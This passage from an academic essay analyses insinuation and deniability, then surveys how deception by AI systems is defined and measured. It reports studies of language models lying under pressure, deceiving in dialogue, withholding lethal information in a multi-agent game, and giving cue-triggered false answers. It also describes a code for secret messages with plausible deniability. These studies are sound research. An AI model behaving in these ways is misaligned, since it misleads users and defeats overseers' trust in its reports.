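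This is a good answer for an interpretation that the hearer has already thought of, but it is less helpful for finding one. If b never thinks of odometer fraud, b can't add "He turns back odometers" to the game and test it. Asher and Lascarides acknowledge a related gap. Their games give the best choice in the small game and in the larger one, but not the reasoning that takes the prosecutor from one to the other. To describe that reasoning, they add a logic of beliefs and preferences, which the hearer can revise as new evidence comes in.

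The reply also assumes that every implication can be stated outright in some message. Bronston's can, because the question had only two answers, but the seller's may not be so definite. "Have the mileage checked" could suggest that the dealer turns back odometers, that he buys from people who do, or just that he isn't careful. If s had none of these definitely in mind, there is no single sentence for b to add to the game, and s can honestly answer "no" to a direct question about any one of them.

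## Is an insinuation meant to be recognised?

A seller who does have something definite in mind may still not want the buyer to realise this. Suppose s advises b to have the mileage checked next door, hoping that b will conclude q, that the dealer turns back odometers. If s wants b to recognise this aim, insinuating is a way of communicating, and Grice's theory should cover it. But s may instead want b to conclude q without noticing the aim, which is more like planting evidence.

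Witek (2024), in *Gricean insinuation and the fake one-way mirror effect*, traces the difficulty to two plausible ideas. The first is that an insinuation conveys a message off the record, so the speaker can deny it and the hearer can ignore it. The second is Grice's idea that speakers want hearers to recognise their intentions, which gives speakers a reason to make those intentions clear. Someone who turns down a trip to the cinema by saying "I have to study for an exam" can add "so I can't come", which is redundant but harmless. But if the seller adds "because he turns back odometers", the message is on the record and is no longer an insinuation.

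### Showing without telling

Grice thought that a speaker who means something has three intentions: to produce a response in the hearer, to get the hearer to recognise this intention, and to make that recognition part of the hearer's reason for responding. Strawson (1964) argued in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts* that somebody could have all three and still not be telling the hearer anything.

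The philosopher Stephen Schiffer later gave an example of the same kind. Paul is inspecting a house he may buy, and his friend Alice thinks it has rats. She puts a river rat where he will see it. She knows he is watching her do this, but he doesn't know that she knows. Paul sees that she has staged the evidence, but reasons that she wouldn't do so unless the house really had rats, so he believes it does. Alice wanted him to believe it, wanted him to recognise that she wanted this, and wanted that recognition to be his reason for believing it. Yet she hasn't told him that the house has rats.

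Strawson's remedy was to add a fourth intention, that the hearer recognise the second one. Two abbreviations make this easier to follow at the car dealer's:

- M = Int_s Bel_b q (s wants b to believe q)
- R = Int_s Bel_b M (s wants b to recognise M)

A seller who openly accuses the dealer has both intentions and wants b to recognise both. Alice has the equivalents of M and R, but hides R. Schiffer also described a case in which the speaker hides an even higher intention, so four conditions aren't enough either. Complete openness seems to need an endless series of conditions, as common belief does. Some critics object that no human mind could hold infinitely many intentions. For the similar case of common knowledge, Pinker and colleagues answer that people can know infinitely many things if a finite rule generates them all.

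### Insinuation as a covert act

Strawson thought that insinuating wasn't communicating in this sense. Witek quotes him as writing that the hearer is meant "to suspect, but not more than suspect" the intention. Speakers who tell somebody something must be willing to admit what they are doing, and Strawson used this to explain why they can also do it with an explicit performative. An insinuating speaker can't admit it without revealing what the hearer was only meant to suspect, which in his view explains why "I insinuate" fails.

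Bach and Harnish classify innuendo as a covert collateral act. A collateral act is something a speaker does alongside a speech act or in place of one, such as joking or changing the subject. It is covert if the speaker intends the hearer not to recognise the intention behind it. In their example, a speaker gives colleagues a matter-of-fact account of a conversation between two agents on their side, Sparsky and Krasny. The speaker mentions that Sparsky didn't look at all upset when Krasny told him another agent had lost his cover. The colleagues may conclude that Sparsky is a traitor, but not because they recognise that the speaker wants them to.

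Bach and Harnish say that the speaker gets the hearer to think the speaker believes something, and thereby to believe it too, without the hearer noticing that this was the aim. In the car dealer example, b would come to believe Bel_s q and then q, but not M. Bach and Harnish contrast this with ordinary indirect speech acts, where speakers expect hearers to recognise the intention and so can't plausibly deny it. They also hold that Sparsky's accuser is not responsible for the inference.

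They describe two similar tricks. A boy who asks a girl "Are you doing anything tonight?" can intend it as an invitation if she says no and as a mere question if she says yes. A speaker who says "Fortunately, the CIA is no longer involved in political assassinations" implies without stating that it used to be, and leaves the hearer to raise the matter or let it pass.

Attardo (1999) holds in *Covert Speech Acts and their Meaning* that a covert speech act succeeds only if the hearer is unaware of the speaker's intention. According to *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability*, David Bell also followed Bach and Harnish on this point. In one of his examples, a woman tries to worry a friend by passing on a rumour that the friend's partner is unfaithful, and the friend takes it as a kindness.

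*Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability* suggests calling the rumour "innuendo" and keeping "insinuation" for remarks whose point the hearer is meant to recognise. For example, a customer who wants to be served first might tell a waiter that he is very hungry and is sure people don't tip very well here. The bribe fails if the waiter doesn't recognise it.

Witek adds that a remark can be covert without being an insinuation. In his example, which comes from the philosopher Mary Kate McGowan, one parent tells the other, within their daughter's hearing, that Santa only comes if the children are asleep. The speaker wants the daughter to go to bed early without noticing that the remark was meant for her.

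The waiter example is a good counterexample to the covert view for bribes, threats and other offers, because nobody can accept an offer without recognising it. It is weaker for insinuations meant to change beliefs. The colleagues can come to distrust Sparsky, and b can come to distrust the dealer next door, without wondering what the speaker wanted. The covert view is therefore still a reasonable account of some smears, though not of everything people call insinuation.

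### Communicated, but off the record

The opposite view is that insinuating speakers do communicate. Camp, in *Just saying, just kidding*, holds that when an insinuation succeeds, everybody involved knows what the speaker meant, and knows that the others know, but the speaker can still get away with denying it. She cites a 1926 newspaper report of bank robbers in Detroit who picked up a cashier on the street, asked him about his children, and asked whether it wouldn't be a pity if anything happened to break up his nice little family. The questions reportedly brought him to the verge of hysteria, and they would not have worked as a threat if he had thought the robbers were just making conversation.

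Camp had explained in 2018 how such a denial can work. *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability* describes her idea as a gap between what is obvious to both people and what both will admit is obvious. A speaker who denies the message pretends to have been in a slightly different conversation. The driver offering a veiled bribe pretends that he was asking to pay the fine on the spot. The seller can also pretend to have been giving the usual advice about used cars.

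Camp makes the gap precise with the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's distinction between common ground and common belief. Common ground is what everyone accepts for the purposes of the conversation, believes that everyone accepts, and so on. People can accept something without believing it, or believe it without accepting it. According to Witek, Camp thinks that an insinuation changes what the two people believe in common but not the common ground. She also thinks that insinuating speakers typically want hearers to recognise that the message is off the record and that the speaker is prepared to deny it. Witek objects that both people would then already need the concepts of deniability and off-record communication. This doesn't seem too demanding for adults, since b only has to see that s would say no if asked.

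Elizabeth Fricker, a philosopher who compared stating with insinuating in 2012, holds that speakers take full responsibility for the truth of what they communicate only when they state it. A seller who insinuates q may be blameworthy for spreading suspicion, but hasn't vouched for q as they would have by stating it.

Camp also thinks that the hearer is partly responsible for working out an off-record message, but she gives speakers less protection. She holds them answerable for an insinuated message if every reasonable interpretation of their words commits them to it. The test is how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to interpret the words in that situation, whatever the actual speaker later claims to have meant. So a seller who said "Of course, the mileage next door is always whatever he needs it to be" could hardly escape responsibility by claiming to have given general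 advice.

### A message half hidden

Witek looks for a position between the two. Bach and Harnish had said in passing that a covert act might succeed as long as the hearer doesn't recognise the intention as one the speaker wanted recognised. Witek builds his account on this weaker condition. The seller wants b to believe M but not R, so the act is partly overt and partly covert.

Alice's rat fits this pattern, and so does one of Grice's examples. Ann is playing bridge against her boss and wants him to win. Whenever she has a good hand, she fakes a spontaneous smile. She wants him to realise that she is smiling to let him know about her hand, but she doesn't want him to know that she wants him to realise this.

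Witek compares the result to a fake one-way mirror. Sally and Harry are sitting on a bench with a pane of glass between them, and both see their friend John get off a bus. Harry wrongly thinks that Sally can see only her own reflection in the glass. He believes that she saw John, but doesn't believe that she knows he saw John too. In conversation, speakers can create this effect by pretending not to care whether the hearer has understood. For example, s might mention the mileage while sorting through papers, without looking up to see how b reacts. The buyer can tell what s wants b to think, but not whether s meant b to notice this.

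Witek's account has trouble with the denial it is supposed to explain. If b asks "Are you saying that he turns back odometers?", the natural denial is "No, that never crossed my mind." This denies M, but on this account b already believes M and so has no reason to believe the denial. Instead, s can credibly deny R by saying something like "I wasn't trying to tell you anything." That may clear s of having told b that the dealer is a cheat, but b can still suspect that s wanted b to think so.

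Witek accepts that the account doesn't fit the veiled bribe, since an officer would take the driver's denial as a blatant lie. He thinks that people use the word "insinuation" for several different things and that no single account will cover them all.

### Where common belief fails

Pinker and colleagues offer another possibility, that both people recognise the insinuation but it doesn't become common knowledge. Suppose Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings and she says no. Both know that he made a sexual advance and that she turned it down. But she can wonder whether he thinks she missed the point, and he can wonder whether she thinks he didn't understand her refusal.

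The table shows how these accounts apply to the odometer remark. Its entries are reconstructions, since only Witek writes out the nested beliefs, and he does so for a different remark.

| Account | Does s want b to believe M? | Does s want b to believe R? | Where common belief or acceptance fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open accusation | Yes | Yes | Nowhere |
| Strawson | No, only to suspect it | No | b doesn't believe M |
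| Bach and Harnish; Attardo | No | No | b doesn't believe M |
| Witek | Yes | No | b believes M but not R |
| Pinker and colleagues | Yes | Left open | b doesn't believe that s believes that b believes M |
| Camp | Yes | Yes | Both believe M and R, but they don't accept M as part of the conversation |

Most of the earlier models can at least state the covert view, which needs only belief and intention: s intends Bel_b q and intends ¬Bel_b M. FIPA's Unc_b M comes close to expressing Strawson's view, but it requires b to think M more likely than not. A probability would be better, because people can suspect things they think are probably false. FIPA also can't make q the content of the message, because b would then be entitled to believe both M and R.

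Witek's condition is also easy to write down, as M ∧ R ∧ Int_s ¬Bel_b R. It is harder to explain why b would not believe R. Cohen and Levesque's default rule would have to cover messages that b infers as well as sentences that s utters. Even then, a default conclusion stands unless b believes the contrary. Witek says that the hearer may merely be unsure whether the speaker wanted to be understood, and being unsure wouldn't block the conclusion. To block it, the seller's show of indifference would have to convince b that s wasn't trying to be understood.

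The action models of dynamic epistemic logic handle doubt better. The model suggested earlier, in which b can't tell whether the remark was innocent advice or something more, fits Strawson's view. In a model that fits Witek's view, b would know that s is trying to make b believe q, and the two events b can't tell apart would differ in whether s wants b to notice the attempt.

Models of belief can't represent Camp's view on their own. If b and s have a common belief in M and R, b's beliefs are the same as they would be after an open accusation. A modeller has to add either a second operator for what the two accept or a public record on which s is not committed to q. The commitment models have such a record but leave out the beliefs that make the insinuation work, so Camp's view requires both kinds of model. On this view, the seller's denial is also a bald-faced lie about the seller's own intentions,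 and neither expects the other to believe it.

### Whom the denial is for

Witek distinguishes denying a message from cancelling it. If s says "Have the mileage checked, though I'm sure he's honest", the second half cancels the message by preventing b from drawing the wrong conclusion. A denial comes later, after b has challenged s.

He also distinguishes three ways a denial can be plausible. It is contextually plausible if another interpretation of the words fits the conversation, psychologically plausible if the hearer finds it sincere, and epistemically plausible if the hearer can't prove it false. The driver who denies offering a bribe may not convince the officer, but the officer still can't prove the denial false.

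Plausibility also depends on the audience. If s and b had been discussing odometer fraud just before the remark, b won't believe that s was giving general advice, but the dealer next door, who hears about the remark later, might. In one of Camp's examples, President Trump told FBI director James Comey in private that he hoped Comey could let the matter of Michael Flynn go. Comey testified that he took this as a directive. Senator James Risch, who hadn't been there, was among those who denied that Trump had meant it as one.

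This difference helps with a puzzle about hopeless denials. Pinker and colleagues suggest that even if Sally wouldn't believe Harry's denial, an imagined audience might find it plausible. *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability* replies that if the message is obvious enough, the imagined audience won't find the denial plausible either. That is right if the audience knows everything Sally knows. But Sally may remember Harry saying he has no etchings, and a neighbour who overheard the invitation on the stairs wouldn't know this.

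*Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability* argues that a speaker can deliberately choose deniable words without intending to deny what they meant. For example, a tactful seller might mention the mileage indirectly and answer "Yes, I'm afraid so" as soon as b asks.

### A formal definition of deniability

*Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (Cheng, Kim and Tam, 2026) defines deniability towards an onlooker mathematically. The definition applies to what the receiver of a message does afterwards, because an action can show that someone had private information. The paper's example is Martha Stewart, who sold all her shares in ImClone shortly before bad news about the company became public, which led investigators to suspect a private tip.

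Suppose that b is considering a car, and a mechanic who knows its condition wants to help b without s finding out. The seller is now the onlooker, and sees a public inspection report x, a code word y from the mechanic, and the offer that b makes. Only the mechanic and b know how the code word relates to the report. Cheng and colleagues impose two conditions:

- Secrecy: each code word is equally likely whatever the car's condition, so the word alone tells s nothing.
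- Plausible deniability: any offer that b might make after x and y could also be the best offer for some buyer who had seen only x.

The second condition allows for different tastes. The seller doesn't know how b weighs risk against price. But s does know that b favours higher offers for better cars, and would make a standard offer without any information. Let U be the set of tastes, u, that fit this description, and let a(x, y, u) be the offer that a buyer with tastes u makes. Then for every u in U, and every x and y that can occur together, there must be some u′ in U such that

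a(x, y, u) is a best offer for u′, given x alone.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the offers a report can justify depend on how its likelihood changes with the car's condition. If the report is more likely the worse the car is, it can justify only the standard offer or a lower one. If it is more likely the better the car is, it can justify only the standard offer or a higher one. A report that is equally likely for every car justifies only the standard offer. If the likelihood goes up and then down, or down and then up, the report can justify any offer. In one of their examples with three conditions, the chances of such a report are 20%, 30% and 20%.

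Invented numbers show how the two conditions work together. Half of all cars are sound and half are bad. The report is unfavourable for 75 of every 100 bad cars and favourable for 75 of every 100 sound ones, so it is wrong a quarter of the time. The mechanic could use either of these codes:

| Code | How the mechanic uses it | What b learns | Secret? | Deniable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" or "wrong" | Says whether the report is correct | Always the car's true condition | Yes | No |
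| "Trust" or "ignore" | Says "trust" for two thirds of correct reports, and "ignore" for the rest and for all wrong ones | The car's true condition half the time, and otherwise nothing | Yes | Yes |

Both codes are secret because the mechanic says "right" for 75 of every 100 cars and "trust" for 50, whether the cars are sound or bad. But with the first code, b sometimes sees an unfavourable report, hears "wrong", and makes a high offer. Since an unfavourable report can't justify a high offer, s will then know that b had help.

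With the second code, b makes a low or standard offer after an unfavourable report, and a high or standard offer after a favourable one. Each of these offers has an innocent explanation. Cheng and colleagues' results imply that no other code satisfying both conditions would be more useful to b here.

The mechanic hides nothing about the code from b, so the model can't show which of Strawson, Witek and Camp is right about what the speaker hides from the hearer. But a modeller could adapt the definition to the odometer remark by replacing offers with remarks and tastes with aims. The remark would be deniable to the dealer next door if, given what the dealer knows, some seller with innocent aims would have made it.

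On either version of the definition, one possible innocent explanation is enough, however unlikely. This makes the definition a form of contextual plausibility, and an onlooker could still disbelieve the excuse or check it. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Stewart claimed that she had already agreed to sell if the price fell below $60. Cheng and colleagues point out that this is the right kind of excuse, since the share price was public. The commission alleged that the agreement was made up.

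### What evidence would favour each account

Lee and Pinker's experiments on indirect speech bear on these disagreements. They gave people stories in which a character makes a risky request, varied how polite and direct the wording was, and asked them to judge the characters' intentions and reactions. Lee and Pinker argue that indirect wording prevents common knowledge even when the speaker knows that the hearer is willing. But someone reading a story about an insinuation may judge it differently from the person it was aimed at.

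A more direct test would put people in the buyer's position and question them after the remark about the mileage. Does the seller want you to think the dealer is dishonest? Did the seller want you to notice that? Does the seller know that you noticed? If the seller denied it, would you believe the denial, and would you still hold the seller to the accusation?

Strawson's view would gain support if successful insinuations left people suspicious but unsure on the first question, and stopped working once people became sure. On Bach and Harnish's view, and on Attardo's, the buyers who most distrust the dealer should include many who never noticed what the seller was doing. On Witek's view, people should be confident about the first question but not the second, and their answers to the second should depend on whether the seller watches their reaction or goes on sorting papers. Witek says he knows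 little about which cues matter and that finding out would take an experiment. On Pinker and colleagues' view, confidence should hold up at first and fall by the third question.

Camp's view would have the most support if people were confident about all three questions and disbelieved the denial, but still didn't treat the seller as having made an accusation. To rule out a lack of proof as the explanation, the experiment could include a recording of the seller admitting to a colleague what the remark was for. If b still treated the seller differently from someone who had accused the dealer openly, doubt about what s meant couldn't explain the difference.

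People might well answer the same questions differently about a veiled bribe, because the officer has to recognise the offer to accept it. If they were sure that the driver wanted to be understood but unsure whether the seller did, the covert and communicative accounts could both be right, each about a different kind of insinuation.

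## Does deception require an intention?

Asking people what the seller wanted them to notice makes sense if the seller is a person, but a seller program may not want anything. Philosophers wrote most of the definitions above for human speakers, and many of these definitions require an intention to deceive. If deception requires one, we have to say what a program's intentions are before we can say whether it deceives anyone.

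The main argument for requiring an intention is that honest mistakes would otherwise count as deception. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, note that critics find the traditional definition, "to cause to believe what is false", too broad for this reason. Under that definition, a mechanic who misreads a gauge and misinforms a customer has deceived them. The remedy also depends on whether the mechanic intended to mislead, because a better gauge can prevent mistakes but doesn't remove a motive to lie.

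One argument against requiring an intention is that nobody can observe one, least of all a program's. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) mentions researchers who left intention out of their definition of lying because it is "not clearly defined for LLMs". Another argument is that the buyer, b, overpays for a crashed car by the same amount whether s lied or made a mistake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates accidental errors from deliberate dishonesty in AI systems, but treats untrue statements as harmful in either case.

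### Reading beliefs and intentions from behaviour

Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli responded to the first of these arguments in 2023 with a definition that refers only to how agents behave. They used structural causal games, which are diagrams of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition, s deceives b about p if:

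- s intentionally causes b's decision,
- b believes p, and p is false, and
- s does not believe p.

An agent believes p if it acts as though it had observed that p is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that p is false. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if it chose its action in order to get that outcome. We test this by asking whether the agent would have been willing to do something else if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

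Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a weak army that pretends to be strong so that its enemy won't attack. Their payoffs also fit the car sale. Suppose that nine out of ten cars are undamaged. Getting the full price is worth 2 to s, and describing the car accurately is worth 1, perhaps because it avoids an argument later. The buyer wants to pay the full price only for an undamaged car, and does so unless s admits an accident. For a crashed car, the seller's payoffs are:

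| What s says | If b's price depends on the answer | If b will pay the full price anyway |
|---|---|---|
| "It has never been in an accident" | 2 | 2 |
| "It has been in an accident" | 1 | 3 |

The seller s lies because lying yields 2 and telling the truth yields 1. If the full price were already guaranteed, s would tell the truth, because that would yield 3 and lying would yield 2. So s lies to get the full price, and the first condition holds. The second holds because b pays what b would have paid after seeing that the car was undamaged, and would have paid less after seeing the damage. The third holds because s says "never" about every car, regardless of what s observes.

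By the same reasoning, s doesn't believe ¬p either, even after reading the repair bill. The seller's only decision in this game is what to say, and the accident doesn't affect that decision. The definition therefore can't distinguish a liar from a bluffer who never looked into the car's history. A modeller could fix this by adding a decision that the accident affects, such as the lowest price s will accept.

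Suppose s is a program that looks up each car in a database and repeats what it finds. Somebody has entered "no accidents" for this car by mistake. The program answers "never" and b pays the full price, which the program may even have been designed to achieve. But it would have answered differently if the entry had recorded an accident, so it believes p and doesn't deceive b. If the dealer made the false entry on purpose, the dealer is deceiving b through the program. If the program has instead been trained to ignore the entry and always answer "never", it no longer believes p.

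The first condition looks too weak, since it requires s to intend b's decision but not b's false belief. As with O'Neill's definition of deception, s can then count as deceiving a buyer whose false belief came from an old advertisement, for example if s knows the belief is false and closes the sale by offering a discount. Philosophers who count silence as deception might accept this result, but others would not.

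Sahbane and colleagues also used the definition to train agents. One method removed an agent's ability to influence the other player during training. This made the agent honest in the war game. But it learned nothing in a second game, where it could earn points only by telling the other player a number, because informing someone is also a way of influencing them. Another method rejected only the strategies that met the definition of deception, and it found the best honest strategy in both games.

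### Side effects, and a test on GPT-4

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues developed the account of intention further. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still start it if her car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car is only a side effect. Similarly, if a seller mentions the inspection because the law requires it and merely foresees that b will infer p, the seller doesn't intend b to believe p.

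In symbols, let π be the agent's actual strategy, π′ an alternative and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y if

expected payoff of π ≤ expected payoff of π′ with Y fixed as it would be under π,

and no smaller set would do. The sets allow for mixed motives. If s lies both to earn a commission and to win a sales contest, and neither would be enough alone, s intends both.

These are the payoffs the agent expects, so the definition depends on the agent's beliefs about the world. Since researchers can't easily inspect those beliefs, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, in which they guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They told the language model GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It hinted at the fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and continued when the user mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana"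 but not "apple".

The two versions can disagree about a seller who loses nothing by lying. If b has already paid, s does equally well by lying or telling the truth, so under the first version s lied to get the money. But a seller with no preference may go on lying, and then under the behavioural test s did not intend to get the money. Ward and colleagues prove that the versions agree for agents that always choose the best option and depart from the alternative only when they gain by it.

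The test can also fail because guaranteeing an outcome in a prompt may change other things that affect the model's response. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make C-4. The added sentence might instead have revealed what the instructions were for, or made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm.

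### Measuring what happens to the listener

Biologists describe animals as deceptive without settling what the animals intend. Some female fireflies imitate the mating signals of another species to lure and eat its males. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* applies the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of such signals to AI. A signal carries misinformation if it makes the true state seem less likely to the receiver, or a false one more likely. It is deceptive if it systematically carries misinformation and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense.

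The word "systematically" excludes honest mistakes without requiring an intention. Natural selection can make an animal's signals systematic, and training can do the same for a program. One wrong database entry wouldn't count as deception, but a database that regularly omits accidents, to the dealer's profit, could make the program deceptive even if nobody planned it.

Abdulhai and colleagues leave out the sender's benefit too and score only how far a conversation moves the listener from the truth. They had pairs of language models hold conversations in four settings: a seller inviting a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and two agents dividing up items. Another model estimated the listener's beliefs about a list of facts. With n as the number of remarks the speaker made, the score, called belief misalignment, is

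(distance from the truth afterwards − distance from the truth beforehand) / n,

where the distance adds up the listener's errors on all the facts.

Suppose b starts out 50% confident that the car is undamaged, which is false, and 50% confident that its tyres are new, which is true. The distance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If s denies the accident and b becomes 90% confident that the car is undamaged, the distance rises to 1.4 and the score is 0.4. But if s also says truthfully that the tyres are new, and b becomes 90% confident of that, the distance falls to 1 and the score is 0. So a truth about the tyres can cancel out a lie about the accident in the score, which a buyer would be unlikely to accept.

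Even so, the score matched people's judgements fairly well. Twenty annotators rated how deceptive 60 of the conversations were, and their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment. The correlation was 0.74 for a measure of how much the listener's beliefs changed in either direction, and 0.67 for a count of remarks that a judge model classified as deceptive.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that models deceived in about 26% of turns without being told to. This figure appears to come from the judge's count, which averages 26% over the four settings, rather than from the measure of belief misalignment. Belief misalignment, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged 0.41 across the models. Training models to follow instructions lowered this score in some settings and raised it in others. For the largest Llama model, it rose from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house viewing.

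They then trained a smaller Llama model on the house viewing, using reinforcement learning over whole conversations with a penalty for belief misalignment. The resulting model scored 0.11 for misalignment, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained version and 0.42 for the model before instruction training. Its task success was 0.40, about a quarter lower than the standard version's 0.53, though Abdulhai and colleagues say that performance did not suffer significantly. Ordinary training on a filtered set of conversations reduced misalignment less, to 0.25, but kept task success at 0.52.

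How broadly deception is defined can matter even more than which score is used. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) ran a game in which four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it, and the fourth is a "death room" where agents lose points. Only one agent knows which room is the death room. Casey and colleagues count this agent as deceptive if it neither shares the information nor uses it to help the others, whatever it intends.

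By this standard, eight recent models deceived in 73% of 392 runs. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Opus 5 and two others. In nearly all of these runs, the model proposed the death room to another agent, stayed silent, or went along with a plan that put somebody in it. Only one run fell into the category for false statements. The agents had instructions to maximise their scores, and the informed agent was told that its knowledge was secret, so it may sometimes have stayed silent just to follow the rules.

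### Asking the model what it believes

A third group of researchers tests whether a model's statements match its beliefs, which requires a way to find out what it believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask a model about a fact while it is under pressure to say something false, for example while it is writing a press statement for a company. They also ask about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no fact. If the neutral answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief. They count the model's statement under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief. They don't test for an intention to mislead, but they write scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly mislead somebody.

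Ren and colleagues list lying rates for ten models, ranging from 26.6% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest. When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied, its answers agreed with their classification 83.6% of the time. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a later study that used the same method and found that about 83% of models yielded to pressure.

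A program that repeats a false database entry would pass this test, because it gives the same wrong answer with or without pressure. Under belief misalignment, the program would get the same penalty as a liar who left b with the same beliefs.

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how likely each answer was to be true and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. These ratings correspond to the belief and the commitment that separate the earlier theories of assertion. On a set of ethical dilemmas, Qwen3-32B was told to give false answers and sound as certain as possible. It rated how firmly it could defend its answers at 0.85 on average, and their likelihood of being true at 0.05.

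Low reported belief also helped identify deceptive answers when nobody had asked Qwen to deceive. A randomly chosen deceptive answer had a lower reported belief than a randomly chosen honest one about 88% of the time on one set of questions and about 86% on another. Guessing would give 50%.

The method failed on models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the message contained an irrelevant cue, such as a woman's name. Two of these models rated their false answers as 84% and 87% likely to be true, on average. Yet without the cue, they answered at least 90% of the same questions correctly. The same false answer therefore looks like a lie if the tester leaves the cue out of the neutral question, but like an honest mistake if the tester includes it.

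The main doubt about calling these states beliefs is that the neutral question is also a prompt, and training has shaped the answer to it too. Ren and colleagues reply that by "belief" they mean only a consistent pattern of answers, and that models use the same fact in different tasks. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will also give directions to Paris when asked the way to the capital. They add that larger models pass their consistency checks more often. This justifies the word "belief" for facts that a model relies on everywhere, but less so when its answers change with an irrelevant cue. Asad and colleagues say that they measured reports, not verified beliefs.

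There is some evidence that these tests measure more than a habit of answering questions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method for adjusting a model's internal activity towards honesty. The method raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2%. When Casey and colleagues applied it to another model in their room game, deceptive runs fell from 86% to 0% at the strongest setting.

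### One answer from three sellers

Suppose b asks whether the car has ever been in an accident, and the seller program answers "No, never." The car has been in one. Three different programs could have given this answer:

- The liar has read about the accident and denies it to get the full price. It would admit the accident if b had already paid.
- The clerk repeats a false entry in its database.
- The creature of habit was trained on sales figures and now says "never" to every customer, even those who have already paid. It reports the accident correctly when the dealer takes stock.

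| Criterion | Liar | Clerk | Creature of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues, with the behavioural test of intention | Deceives b | Doesn't, because it believes p | Doesn't, because it has no intention |
| Skyrms | Deceives b if it does this regularly | Doesn't, unless such errors are regular and profitable | Deceives b |
| Belief misalignment | Same score | Same score | Same score |
| MASK, with stocktaking as the neutral question | Lies | Honest but wrong | Lies |

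The case of the clerk is the best argument for considering more than effects, since b ends up with the same false belief though nobody tried to mislead b. The best argument against requiring an intention is the creature of habit, which misleads every buyer of a crashed car and makes money for the dealer. A test of intention wouldn't count this as deception, because the creature would do the same for no reward. Skyrms's criterion handles both cases well, but it doesn't count a liar who lies only once as deceptive. Sobel's definition, which compares b's beliefs with those another message would have produced, doesn't depend on the seller's reasons either.

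Three experiments would tell the programs apart. Correcting the database entry would change only the clerk's answer, and guaranteeing the full price would change only the liar's. Asking about the accident during stocktaking would show that the creature of habit still has the information.

These results wouldn't by themselves settle whether deception requires an intention, but further tests could show whether the distinction is useful. Suppose programs like the liar also mislead people in new situations whenever that benefits them, while programs like the creature of habit mislead only when somebody asks about accidents. Knowing a program's intention would then help researchers predict behavior that they couldn't predict from a score based on the listener's beliefs, which would be a good reason to keep intention in the definition. If both kinds of program behaved alike in new situations, researchers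 would lose little by leaving intention out.

Researchers could run a test of this kind in the room game by guaranteeing the informed agent a food room to itself and seeing whether it still proposes the death room to others. They would also have to check that the guarantee hadn't changed how the model understood the game, as the extra sentence may have done in the C-4 case.

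## Do message types and rules against lying reach hints and evasions?

Only researchers who control a program can guarantee its payoff and see whether its behaviour changes. A buyer's agent dealing with a stranger's seller program can see only its messages. FIPA tried to make messages trustworthy by giving each one a type and letting agents inform others only of what they believed. Developers who build agents on language models could similarly require message labels and penalise false statements. But a seller under such rules might stop denying accidents and instead mislead buyers with true statements about inspections, which neither the labels nor the penalties would catch.

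### What A2A and MCP fix about a message

Developers have proposed several protocols for these agents since 2024. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) names two as the most popular: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects language models to tools and data sources, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which connects agents with each other.

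The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a message as one turn of communication between a client and a remote agent, with a role and one or more parts. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, which documents a version from before the 1.0 release, lists seven fields. If b's program is the client and the seller's program is the remote agent, the lie about the accident looks like this, with invented values:

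| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| message_id | message12 | Identifies the message |
| context_id | sale203 | Groups it with related messages |
| task_id | task7 | Ties it to a piece of work |
| role | agent | Shows that the remote agent is writing to the client |
| content | "It has never been in an accident." | Holds text, files or structured data |
| metadata | (empty) | Holds any extra information |
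| extensions | (empty) | Lists any additions to the protocol that the message uses |

The role field is the closest match to FIPA's message type, but it shows only which side sent the message. An answer, a promise and a lie from the seller's program all have the role "agent". Neither the definition of a message nor the list of fields mentions what the sender believes.

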